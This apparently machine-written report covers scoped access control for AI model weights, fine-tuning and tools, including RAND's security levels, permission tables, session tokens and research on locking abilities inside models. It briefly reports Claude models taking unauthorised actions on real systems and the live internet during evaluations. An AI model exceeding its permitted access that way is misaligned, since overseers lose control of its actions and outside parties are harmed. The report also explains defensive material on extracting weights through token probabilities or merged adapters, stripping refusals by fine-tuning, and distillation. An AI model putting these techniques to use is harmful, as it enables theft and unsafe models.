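# Scoped Access Control for AI Model Weights, Fine-Tuning Interfaces and Tools

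## Weights, fine-tuning, tools and the meaning of scoped access

Scoped access control is the practice of giving a person, a program or an AI agent permission for named operations on a named model for a limited time. The usual alternative is general access, an account on the machines that hold the model, which allows anything those machines can do and stays open until somebody closes it. Scoped permissions are common in computer security. Developers of large AI models have an extra reason to want them, because their most valuable asset is the file of model weights, and a thief who copies it can keep it permanently.

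### What there is to protect

A developer has to guard a model's weights, the interfaces people use to train it further, and the tools it uses to act on other systems.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are the product of everything a developer spends on training, which involves running an enormous quantity of data through thousands of processors. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gave this as a reason for concentrating on weights. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for a finished model to process a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Those prices are two years old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is what attracts thieves. Besides the weights, a thief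 needs only processors and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, and RAND thought he might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

The owner of a stolen password can make it useless by changing it, but a developer cannot recall a copied weight file. The thief can run the model on his own or rented machines, where the developer cannot log its use, refuse requests or shut it down. He also escapes the safeguards that the developer applies to the commercial version, as ProtoThema pointed out in *No one is safe* (2026). By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concern a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

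Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to make it better at some task or to change its manner. Users can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights by sending examples to the developer, whose software does the training. RAND counted fine-tuning among the ordinary ways of accessing a model, both for research inside the laboratory and as a service to outside customers. Access to fine-tuning needs to be controlled because new training can undo the effects of earlier training, including training to refuse dangerous requests. This damage is easier to contain than a theft of the weights, because the developer can delete the altered model as long as it stays on the developer's machines.

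A tool is any program that a model can call, such as a web browser, a mail account or a terminal that runs code. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were intentionally run without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. A developer can cut off a tool in a second, but cannot undo what the model has already done to other people's computers.

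### One afternoon of fine-tuning

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a model on two thousand corrected answers about drug interactions and expects to need one afternoon. Under general access, an administrator gives her an account on the machines that store the weights. She can then fine-tune the model, but she can also copy the weight file, open the other models in the same directory and log in again months later. Anyone who steals her login can do the same.

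Scoped access separates several steps that the account combines. In authentication, an employee proves who she is, for example with a password and a small hardware key. In authorisation, a manager, or a rule that a manager wrote, then determines whether she may do a particular thing now. Either step can fail without the other, so a system may identify her correctly and still let her open a model unrelated to her work.

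If the answer is yes, she receives a credential, which she presents from then on as proof of permission. Passwords and keys are also credentials, but hers is a short-lived session credential that the laboratory issues for a single job or sitting. It comes with a scope, the list of operations, resources and conditions that the credential permits. The operations might be starting one training job, watching its progress and asking the resulting model test questions. The resources would be one base model and one set of examples, and the conditions would be that she works from her office computer between one o'clock and six. The scope doesn't let her read the weight file or delete the logs. It follows the rule of least privilege, which is that each party gets only the permissions its task needs. RAND places this rule in the lowest of its five security levels, alongside password hygiene.

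The time limit restricts what she can do on the laboratory's machines, which can reject her requests after six o'clock, but not what she can do with a copy. If her scope had included reading the weights, she could have transferred a terabyte in under fourteen minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and she would still have had the copy after her credential expired that evening. Deciding which operations to allow therefore has to come before setting the time limit.

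The trusted computing base for a security claim consists of every component and person whose failure would break that claim. Suppose a laboratory lets a researcher run training jobs on a model until six o'clock and claims that she cannot copy the weights. The trusted base for this claim includes the service that checks identities, the service that issues credentials, the training program (which has to read the weights even though she may not), the operating system underneath, and the administrators who can change any of these. It does not include her own computer, because someone who takes it over can run training jobs in her name until six but cannot copy the weights unless the training service has a flaw. Her computer is part of the trusted base for a different claim, that only she runs these jobs. Calling a system secure therefore tells people little unless the developer also states the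 claim.

In this report, "operator" means whoever runs the systems that enforce access, whether that is the developer, its administrators or the cloud company that hosts its machines. AI companies often use the same word for a business that builds a product on their models, but this report calls that business a customer. The distinction matters because the operator issues the credentials that limit researchers, so limiting the operator takes quite different mechanisms.

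### RAND's attackers and levels

Whether these controls are enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both sets of definitions from the earlier RAND report. The table below pairs each class with some of the access measures that RAND adds at the matching level.

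| Class | Who | People and time | Budget | Access measures that RAND adds at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Least privilege, multifactor login, an access log |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, logs of all sensitive interactions |
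| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | A hundred people, a year | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output rate, hardware-protected memory |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, years | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, keys that nobody can recover |

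Each class has all the capacities of the class below it. OC3 includes both syndicates and insiders. Insiders have far less money and skill but start with legitimate access, and RAND grouped the two because it judged the cost of defending against them comparable. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. OC4 and OC5 differ largely in priority. The leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the handful they care about most.

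The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories. It then asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. RAND assigned the matching defence to the level of the weakest class that scored above 1. In its press release, RAND (2024) gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

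Experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about the strong ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever present much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and offered the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt rather than as a standard. A rating on this scale is thus an informed comparison with a list of measures, not the result of an actual attack.

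RAND also advised developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems. The strictest kind is the weight enclave, an isolated set of machines that runs only approved code. A permission system protects only the copies behind it, so a forgotten backup on a less secure server can make it pointless. RAND further recommended reducing the number of people with authorised access. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thought that narrower interfaces to the weights would ease much of this disagreement, which is a large part of the case for scoped access. A researcher who can fine-tune a model without being able to read its weights does not add to the number of people who could steal them. In May 2024,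 RAND found that none of its priority measures, including these two, was widely used, and judged that all of them were feasible within a year.

### Where two laboratories stood in December 2026

RAND's report introduced the scale on which people now rate AI companies' security. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both stood at or just below level 3, citing security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the newspaper's report and got no immediate comment from either company.

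Anthropic told the Financial Times that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and OpenAI said that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal was summarising the newspaper for a small technology site, so the wording deserves some caution. If the objection is right, it matters a good deal, because an outsider can hardly see how many copies of the weights exist or who has to approve a request to access them.

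Other evidence supports the anonymous sources. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who once served on the White House National Security Council and has examined both laboratories' security, saying on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had itself conceded in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers with advanced techniques. According to Faisal, it called such attackers "out of scope" and added that no frontier developer met that bar. Anthropic had already amended its security standard in May 2025, in a version it has since replaced, to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. An earlier newsletter essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had put frontier companies in general at roughly level 3.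 The reported rating is therefore hardly surprising for Anthropic, but the public evidence on OpenAI is thinner and rests mostly on the two unnamed people and Rosen.

Rosen's remedies were to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can reach. Mehta reports that these measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the laboratories should "frankly be required to do a lot more". Scoped access addresses only one of Rosen's remedies, restricting what employees can reach. Stolen credentials are one of RAND's nine categories of attack. The others include flaws in software, bribery, break-ins, tampered supplies and weaknesses in the access system itself.

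A well-scoped credential limits what an attacker can do by stealing it, but it doesn't constrain attackers who can bypass the credential check. If someone tricks the researcher in the earlier example out of her credential at three o'clock, they get three hours of fine-tuning on one model. Someone who finds a flaw in the training service, or bribes the administrator who maintains it, doesn't have to present a credential at all.

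## Deciding who may do what with a model

Someone had to choose the three operations in the drug-interaction researcher's scope, and "access to the model" is too vague to guide that choice. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into the aspects of a model that a developer shares (weights, code, outputs), the style of access (such as sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying), and the group that receives it. They call existing lists of styles provisional, since future models may allow new ones. Whoever writes permissions needs a finer list, with a separate entry for each operation that the developer might allow one person and refuse another.

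### Nine operations

The most common operation is sampling text, which means sending a prompt and getting an answer. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and before each token it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some interfaces let users read those probabilities. Researchers who study how a model arrives at an answer may also want its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes along the way. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer applies on top of an unchanged model. A user can download the adapter as a small file or merge it into the model's own weights, which produces a new full-size weight file.

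| Operation | What it reveals or changes | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample text | Reveals answers and, in bulk, much of the model's skill | No, though it can refuse further requests |
| Read token probabilities | Reveals how strongly the model favoured each token and, in bulk, part of its weights | No, though it can refuse further requests |
| Read activations | Reveals the model's internal computation | No, though it can refuse further requests |
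| Submit a fine-tuning job | Creates an altered model, perhaps with weaker refusals | Yes, by deleting the result |
| Download an adapter | Reveals what the training changed; of little use without the base model | No |
| Merge an adapter | Creates a second full-size weight file | Yes, by deleting the file |
| Read or copy weights | Reveals everything the model can do | No |
| Switch safeguards off | Changes which requests get an answer | The setting, yes; the answers, no |
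| Grant access to others | Changes who can do any of the above | The grant, yes; what people did with it, no |

The right-hand column depends almost entirely on whether anything has left the developer's machines, so a developer with few careful reviewers should assign them to the operations that send something out.

### A permission table for five roles

A laboratory might start from the illustrative table below, which is not any company's policy. The vetted outside researcher is someone whose identity and project the developer has checked. The fine-tuning service is the program that runs training jobs, and the administrator manages accounts.

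| Operation | Customer | Vetted outside researcher | Internal researcher | Fine-tuning service | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample text | Yes | Yes | Yes | To test a finished job | No |
| Read token probabilities | Likeliest few | All, on one named model | All | Yes, to measure training error | No |
| Read activations | No | On one named model | On her project's models | Yes, without passing them on | No |
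| Submit a fine-tuning job | On models offered for it | Within a quota | Yes | No, it only runs them | No |
| Download an adapter | No | No | To research machines | No | No |
| Merge an adapter | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Read or copy weights | No | No | No | Read only | No |
| Switch safeguards off | No | Named filters, one project | Named filters, one project | No | No |
| Grant access to others | Own staff only | No | No | No | With a second approver |

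None of the people in this table can read the weights. The administrator's only permission is to grant permissions to others, because she doesn't need to use the model to do that. She could still open an account in a friend's name and grant it every permission, so a second person must approve each grant.

Each cell in the table looks reasonable alone, but people hold several permissions at once. To test the table, a security team can list what one role's permissions let its holder obtain, add anything the holder could obtain by combining them, and repeat until the list stops growing. If the list includes an operation that the table forbids for that role, the role's permissions together allow it anyway. The team should then repeat the test for two people who cooperate.

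The table fails this test for the vetted outside researcher, who may read every token probability. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, by a matrix *W* that has one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary. The model calculates the probabilities from the resulting *V* scores, *Wh*. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* columns of *W*, where *d* may be a few thousand and *V* a hundred thousand or more. If she collects somewhat more than *d* complete lists, she can find *d* by working out how many of them are independent of each other. A standard factorisation then gives her *W*, apart from an unknown remixing of its columns. (Probabilities fix the scores only up to a constant, which cancels when she subtracts one token's score from the others.) She can therefore copy one layer of the weights by asking questions and reading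 probabilities. Kembery and colleagues warned more generally that access to one component may let users extract information about another. The developer can fix the table by capping the number of complete lists well below *d*, or by showing her only the most likely few tokens.

Granting merge permission to the wrong users would do far more damage, because it could let them recover the original weights. Suppose the laboratory lets internal researchers merge their adapters and download the results of their own jobs. Neither permission looks alarming, since merging happens on the laboratory's machines and a job's result is normally just an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method of making adapters, training leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. Merging produces *W′ = W + BA*. The merged model is also a job result, so the researcher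 who ran the job may download it. She already has *B* and *A*, so she can subtract their product from *W′* to recover the original weights, apart from rounding error.

A customer who may fine-tune a model and then sample from it can come close to switching off its safeguards, even if that operation is forbidden. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. The developer can limit this by keeping the filters that run outside the model on for fine-tuned versions too.

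A customer who only has permission to sample from a model can sometimes distil it by sampling often, which means training a new model on the better model's answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and brings a real improvement on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology. Checking requests one at a time won't catch it, because every request is legitimate. Anthropic has therefore also narrowed what sampling returns. On Fable 5, a smaller model shortens and rewrites much of the text that the main model writes between its tool calls, since that text is especially useful for training. Anthropic calls the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

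OpenAI's Daybreak programme relaxes cyber safeguards for approved users in two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attack testing. According to OpenAI, a Blue user normally gets standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, but can get reduced refusals on all three if her employer's workspace has Red approval. OpenAI presumably intends this, but her permissions then depend on two settings that different people control. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide gives a simpler rule, that reduced refusals on Astra require Red access, and an administrator who had read only that would misjudge her staff's permissions. OpenAI does not allow this combination of Blue user and Red workspace on the newer GPT-6.2 models, which need Red approval and a Red setting on the request.

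### Roles, attributes and capabilities

In role-based access control, an administrator assigns permissions to roles and puts each person into a role. An auditor can quickly see who may do what from a table of these assignments. Roles work less well when people in the same role need different permissions. For example, a researcher studying drug interactions might need one base model for one afternoon, and a laboratory that created a role for every such case would soon have more roles than researchers.

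Attribute-based control decides each request when it is made, by applying a rule to facts about the person, the model and the circumstances. An example is "Internal researchers may fine-tune models belonging to their own project, from an office computer, between one and six." This approach handles exceptions well, but finding out who can fine-tune a given model means running the rule for everybody, and one wrong entry in the staff database can give the wrong person access.

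In capability-based control, the credential carries the permission. It names a model and an operation, and its legitimate holder may perform that operation on that model and nothing else. The holder can also pass on a narrower version, a step called attenuation. This works well for programs. A fine-tuning service, for example, can receive with each job permission to read one base model and write one adapter, so a user can't trick it into using its own permissions to open another model. A program tricked in this way is called a confused deputy. Revoking a permission is harder, because the developer has to know which copies exist or wait for them to expire.

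Commercial systems mix these approaches. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes a grant that Anthropic issues to a customer's organisation. An administrator attaches the grant to a named workspace, and it works only while the workspace meets certain requirements, which is attribute-based control. Restricted tiers also cap the number of users, and every organisation administrator counts towards the cap, even one who never uses the model. This is a sensible way to handle the composition problem, since an administrator could add herself at any time. An organisation that exceeds the cap loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

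OpenAI controls people's access through workspace roles and programs' access through projects. An approved user or program still has to turn Daybreak on for the request. The authority comes from the account or project, so this isn't a true capability system, but it shares the advantage that nobody uses a dangerous permission merely by having it.

Roles are a good way for a laboratory to set the maximum permissions each person can have, because managers and auditors can understand them. Attributes can then narrow those permissions by time, device and project, and a capability can pass the remaining permissions to an individual job.

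### Who qualifies for a restricted tier

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, is screened by classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said that more than 95 per cent of sessions involve no such handover. Claude Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards removed and was at first available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for defenders of important software. For selected biologists, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes the same pairing of two versions for the models' successors, with a separate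 verification programme for each field.

Each of these permissions exempts its holder from safeguards in one subject area. A biologist gets no help with hacking, so the arrangement follows least privilege more closely than a single "trusted" tier would. It also means that anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 as well.

In December 2026, security professionals could apply for three tiers of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covered work such as incident response and malware analysis and was open to individuals. Red Team Access added exploit development and penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. It was open only to organisations, with up to 75 users. Specialized Access was for teams of up to 25 users that tested systems like power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviewed each application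 for this tier together with the US government.

Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also show competence, for example through professional certifications or published work. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test beforehand, and attest to their own security measures, including background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. Every tier forbids some uses, such as extortion and mass destruction of data. A firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs separate approval.

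To vet individuals, OpenAI asks for a government ID and runs a know-your-customer check, as banks do with new clients, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue and must protect their accounts with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply, and members who later disable the protection can lose approval. Daybreak Red is for organisations. Its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

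These checks establish who someone is and how well they protect their account. They are weaker evidence of what that person will do with the model, and they can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, and invited their owners to reapply. Exemptions can also cover people the developer never vetted, as when Anthropic ran its feedback vendors' traffic without the biological filters for eleven months.

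### Does gatekeeping favour incumbents?

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access. Its complaint is about accountability, specifically who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. Without shared standards each laboratory improvises, and RUSI expects trusted-partner status to become a commercial advantage. Kembery and colleagues had also warned that overly restrictive access could concentrate power over AI and hold back safety research. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) counted only about 40 organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which gave critics some support.

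Some of the entry requirements are also easier for established firms to meet. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access can show that its employer has a security programme with a recognised certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty (a reward scheme for reported flaws) that has run for a year, but a three-person startup may have none of these.

The laboratories reply that they are opening access as fast as their safeguards allow. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out a principle of broad access for defenders that grows with trust and validation, and Axios reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. By December,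 an independent researcher could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models, and expect an answer in about two days. Small testing firms could also qualify for the Red Team tier with certified staff and a client reference, or with credit for a recently published vulnerability.

This addresses much of the complaint about numbers but little of the complaint about recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days but may withdraw access at its sole discretion. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed grounds for refusal, including operating where a government could legally compel access and having mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These reasons are understandable, but an honest company in a country with such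 laws can do nothing about them.

Governments can also overrule a developer's decisions about access. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying, and later restored the service. According to RUSI, the episode showed allied users that they could lose a leading model overnight.

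How much these restrictions help depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. The ai.rud.is blogger thinks open models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Mythos 5, in which case the restrictions mostly inconvenience defenders. RUSI agrees that the gap has narrowed sharply but judged that closed models were still better at the hardest part of the work, reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. If RUSI is right, restricting access gives defenders extra time, but less with each strong open release.

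### Rules built into the model

In all these programmes, software around the model checks permissions before letting a request through. Such a check can't protect weights that have left the developer's machines. Özcan and colleagues note that legal terms do little either, as Meta's downloadable models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. Several research groups have therefore tried to make the permission part of the model's own computation.

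The simplest method is to train the model to refuse, or to perform badly, unless the prompt contains a password. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, review this work and find the same weakness throughout. The locked ability is still in the weights, so an attacker who can fine-tune the model can train it to behave as though the password were there. In an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, a few demonstrations were enough to do this.

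Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, put the restricted ability into separate parts of mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Huang and Singh froze an existing 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, added 16 private experts to each of two layers and trained only those. A trusted service outside the prompt marks each request as authorised or not. Before the router chooses, the software sets its scores for the wrong pool of experts to minus infinity, so an unauthorised request cannot reach a private expert. The system denies access if the authorisation is missing or malformed, and users cannot gain access by claiming in the prompt to be an administrator.

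Huang and Singh claim that private experts never run for an unauthorised request, that training changed nothing except those experts, and that the experts improve performance on particular benchmarks. They test each claim separately. The evidence for the first is strong within its limits. In 64 adversarial scenarios containing 96 events that the system should have refused, no private expert ran, and independent probes on the experts matched the system's own logs. For comparison, they put an ordinary LoRA adapter behind an on-off switch. With the switch off, parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times. That was only about 0.04 per cent of the count with the switch on, but a developer who promised that the adapter was inactive would have been wrong.

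The private experts raised the share of tool-use tasks that the model handled correctly from 50.7 to 72 per cent on one outside benchmark of 75 cases. On a sealed test of 160 harder problems, which Huang and Singh opened only once, the score was effectively unchanged, at 15 per cent before and 14.4 per cent after. They also state that the public part of the model may already have the ability that the private part is meant to restrict. The guarantee also depends on a large trusted computing base, including the identity service, the routing code and the host machine. Someone who steals the whole model can send their own requests to the private experts, so this method gives a developer better logs and a cleaner way to turn access on and off, but no protection against theft.

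El Feghali and colleagues designed their Tiered Language Models for weights that anybody can download. A secret key lists pairs of components in different layers, about 5 per cent of the model's parameters in all, and tells the user to swap their positions. The values stay the same, but the rearranged model has abilities that the public arrangement lacks. Swapping parts of a finished model would only wreck it, so the developer has to train for both arrangements from the beginning:

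1. During general training, the swappable parameters learn only from the rearranged model, while the other 95 per cent learn from both. The public model thereby learns not to depend on the swappable parts.
2. The developer then trains the swappable parameters on private data, through the rearranged model, and adds a penalty whenever the public model's outputs drift. In symbols, it minimises *L*(private) + *β* · *KL*, where *KL* measures the drift and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

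The added computation is modest. The smaller model needed roughly 6 per cent more training steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality on public text, and the extra passes through the rearranged model can add as little as 5 per cent more computation.

In a model of 180 million parameters, the keyed arrangement recalled all 400 invented biographies from its private training, while the public arrangement recalled none. When El Feghali and colleagues attacked the model by fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of the biographies, it learned nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Applying a random part of the key recovered almost nothing until they used more than 90 per cent of the key. They could partly identify the swappable components from the size of their weights, but could not work out how to pair them.

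Their largest model had 650 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and they offer no cryptographic proof. They did not systematically search for the key or analyze the model's activations, and they say that the traces in the weights might help a stronger attacker. Invented biographies are also easy to keep secret, since nobody can work out one person's salary from another's. An attacker who wanted a skill such as hacking could train the public model on their own data without the key.

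Even a perfect version could not enforce a time limit on access. For a model of 100 billion parameters, El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key would take up less than 300 kilobytes, small enough to attach to an email. Anyone who receives the key can apply it once and keep the unlocked model, so the developer could not revoke their access.

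## Issuing credentials that last for one session

Time limits work on the developer's own machines as long as those machines check the credential at every request. The drug-interaction researcher's afternoon of fine-tuning is a simple example of how such a credential works from sign-in to expiry.

### From one o'clock to six

The user signs in with her password and hardware key. The sign-in service sends a random number, and the key signs it together with the website's address, using a secret that never leaves the device. A fake sign-in page has a different address, so a signature she makes there is useless on the real page. A six-digit code sent by text message lacks this protection, because a criminal can type it into the real page seconds after she types it into the fake one.

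The laboratory then checks her laptop. A security chip in the laptop holds another secret key, and the laboratory recorded the matching public key when it issued the machine. The laptop proves which machine it is by signing with the secret key. The public key can check these signatures but cannot make them. Management software also reports whether the laptop encrypts its disk and has the latest updates. This information is weaker evidence than the signature, because an intruder who controls the laptop can falsify it.

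Her software now requests the permissions she wants. A policy service compares the request with the laboratory's rules about her project, the model, the laptop and the time of day. If the request passes, a token service writes the permissions into a short piece of text and signs it. This token is her session credential, and her software attaches it to everything she sends. The token might contain the following fields.

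| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The laboratory's token service | Identifies whose signature to check |
| Subject | The researcher's staff number | Identifies her in the logs |
| Audience | The fine-tuning service | Every other service refuses the token |
| Issued and expires | 13:00 and 18:00 today | Limits the session |
| Token number | A long random number | Lets the laboratory cancel this token or count its use |
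| Key fingerprint | Derived from a key in her laptop | Makes a copied token useless without that key |
| First permission | Start and watch a job on version 3 of one base model | Names the operations and the model |
| Data set | Fingerprint of the file of 2,000 answers | Prevents training on other examples |
| Spending limit | One job, $300 | Caps the cost |
| Second permission | Ask test questions of the model this job produces | Gives access to the result only |

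The token's design follows OAuth 2.0, a framework that many websites use to give one program limited access to another. OAuth originally described permissions with short labels such as "read profile", which are too coarse to specify a data set or an amount of money. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a structured form with standard fields for the type of permission, the actions, the locations, the kinds of data, the specific resource and the level of privilege. Designers can add their own fields, such as the data set and spending limit here.

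An entry permits every combination of the values it lists. If a single entry listed both training and testing, and both the base model and the finished one, the researcher could also train the finished model again, so the table has two separate permissions. The standard requires a token service to refuse any request that contains a field it does not recognise. Without that rule, older software could ignore the spending limit and approve a job of any size.

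The data-set fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file, and altering a single answer changes it. Because the token includes this fingerprint, someone who steals it can only start the job the researcher had planned and query the resulting model. With a general fine-tuning token, the thief could train the model on any data, including examples that weaken its refusals. The drawback is that the researcher needs a new token if she corrects even a typing error in the file.

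When she submits the job, the fine-tuning service checks the signature, the audience and the time, then compares the requested operation and model with the first permission. It also calculates the fingerprint of the uploaded file and compares that. The service has to keep its own record of what she has spent, because a token can't be changed once the token service has signed it, so the token can hold a limit but not a running total. If two copies of the service kept separate totals, she could spend the limit twice.

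The token expires at six and the service then refuses it, so no administrator has to remember to close an account. But a training job that began at half past five may still be running, and the laboratory has to decide in advance whether to let it finish. If the job finishes, the user needs a new token to query the resulting model the next day.

### Bearer tokens and tokens tied to a key

The key fingerprint in the table determines what happens if someone copies the token. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it. The holder sends it with every request, so copies can collect in places where nobody meant to keep them.

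In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found access tokens leaking through logs on sites that host AI models. They analysed 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, where developers publish models and programs built on them. For some applications, Hugging Face put the access token in the web address, which common web-server software logs by default. Any user could read the logs of public applications. Among 1,807 public applications with a remote-editing mode switched on, 15 had leaked tokens that would have let a stranger change their code. That is a small share, but Hugging Face's own training application used the same logging default, and users had made 32,678 public copies of it.

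A sender-constrained token works only with a secret key held by the party the token service issued it to, so someone who finds the token in a log cannot use it. The internet standards body's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends such tokens and describes two methods in practical use.

Mutual TLS makes the proof part of the encrypted connection. In ordinary TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, only the website proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the visitor does too. The service then compares the visitor's key with the fingerprint in the token, and neither side has to sign each request. This suits connections between servers but is awkward in browsers. If a machine in the middle decrypts the traffic, it has to pass on the visitor's certificate and delete any forged one that arrives from outside.

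Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, put proof that the sender holds the right key into each request. The researcher's software signs a statement that contains the kind of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature, confirms that the signing key is the one named in the token, and rejects the statement if it is too old. It can also reject a statement whose number it has already seen. A thief who finds the token and an old statement in a log therefore can't reuse them for long, if at all, and can't sign a new statement without the signing key.

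The signature covers the address of the request but not its contents, so it would still be valid if someone swapped the training file on the way. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent that. The data-set fingerprint in the token also lets the laboratory check the file independently.

Commercial services still use bearer tokens widely. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes two kinds, its ordinary static key and the short-lived token it recommends for production programs. Bearer tokens are simpler for customers, who would otherwise have to create and protect a key on every machine. A laboratory that issues its own laptops has already done most of that work, so a bearer token is harder to justify for a job involving its best model.

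Thieves can also collect tokens by setting up a service that looks genuine and waiting for people to connect to it. The audience field limits the damage, because the real fine-tuning service refuses a token meant for somewhere else. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend using both this restriction and a key, but Fett and colleagues say that audience restriction has proved prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments. This is less of a problem inside a laboratory, which runs all the services and knows their addresses. Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025) proposed further advice in a draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, to cover threats discovered since those two documents were written.

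### Passing on a narrower token

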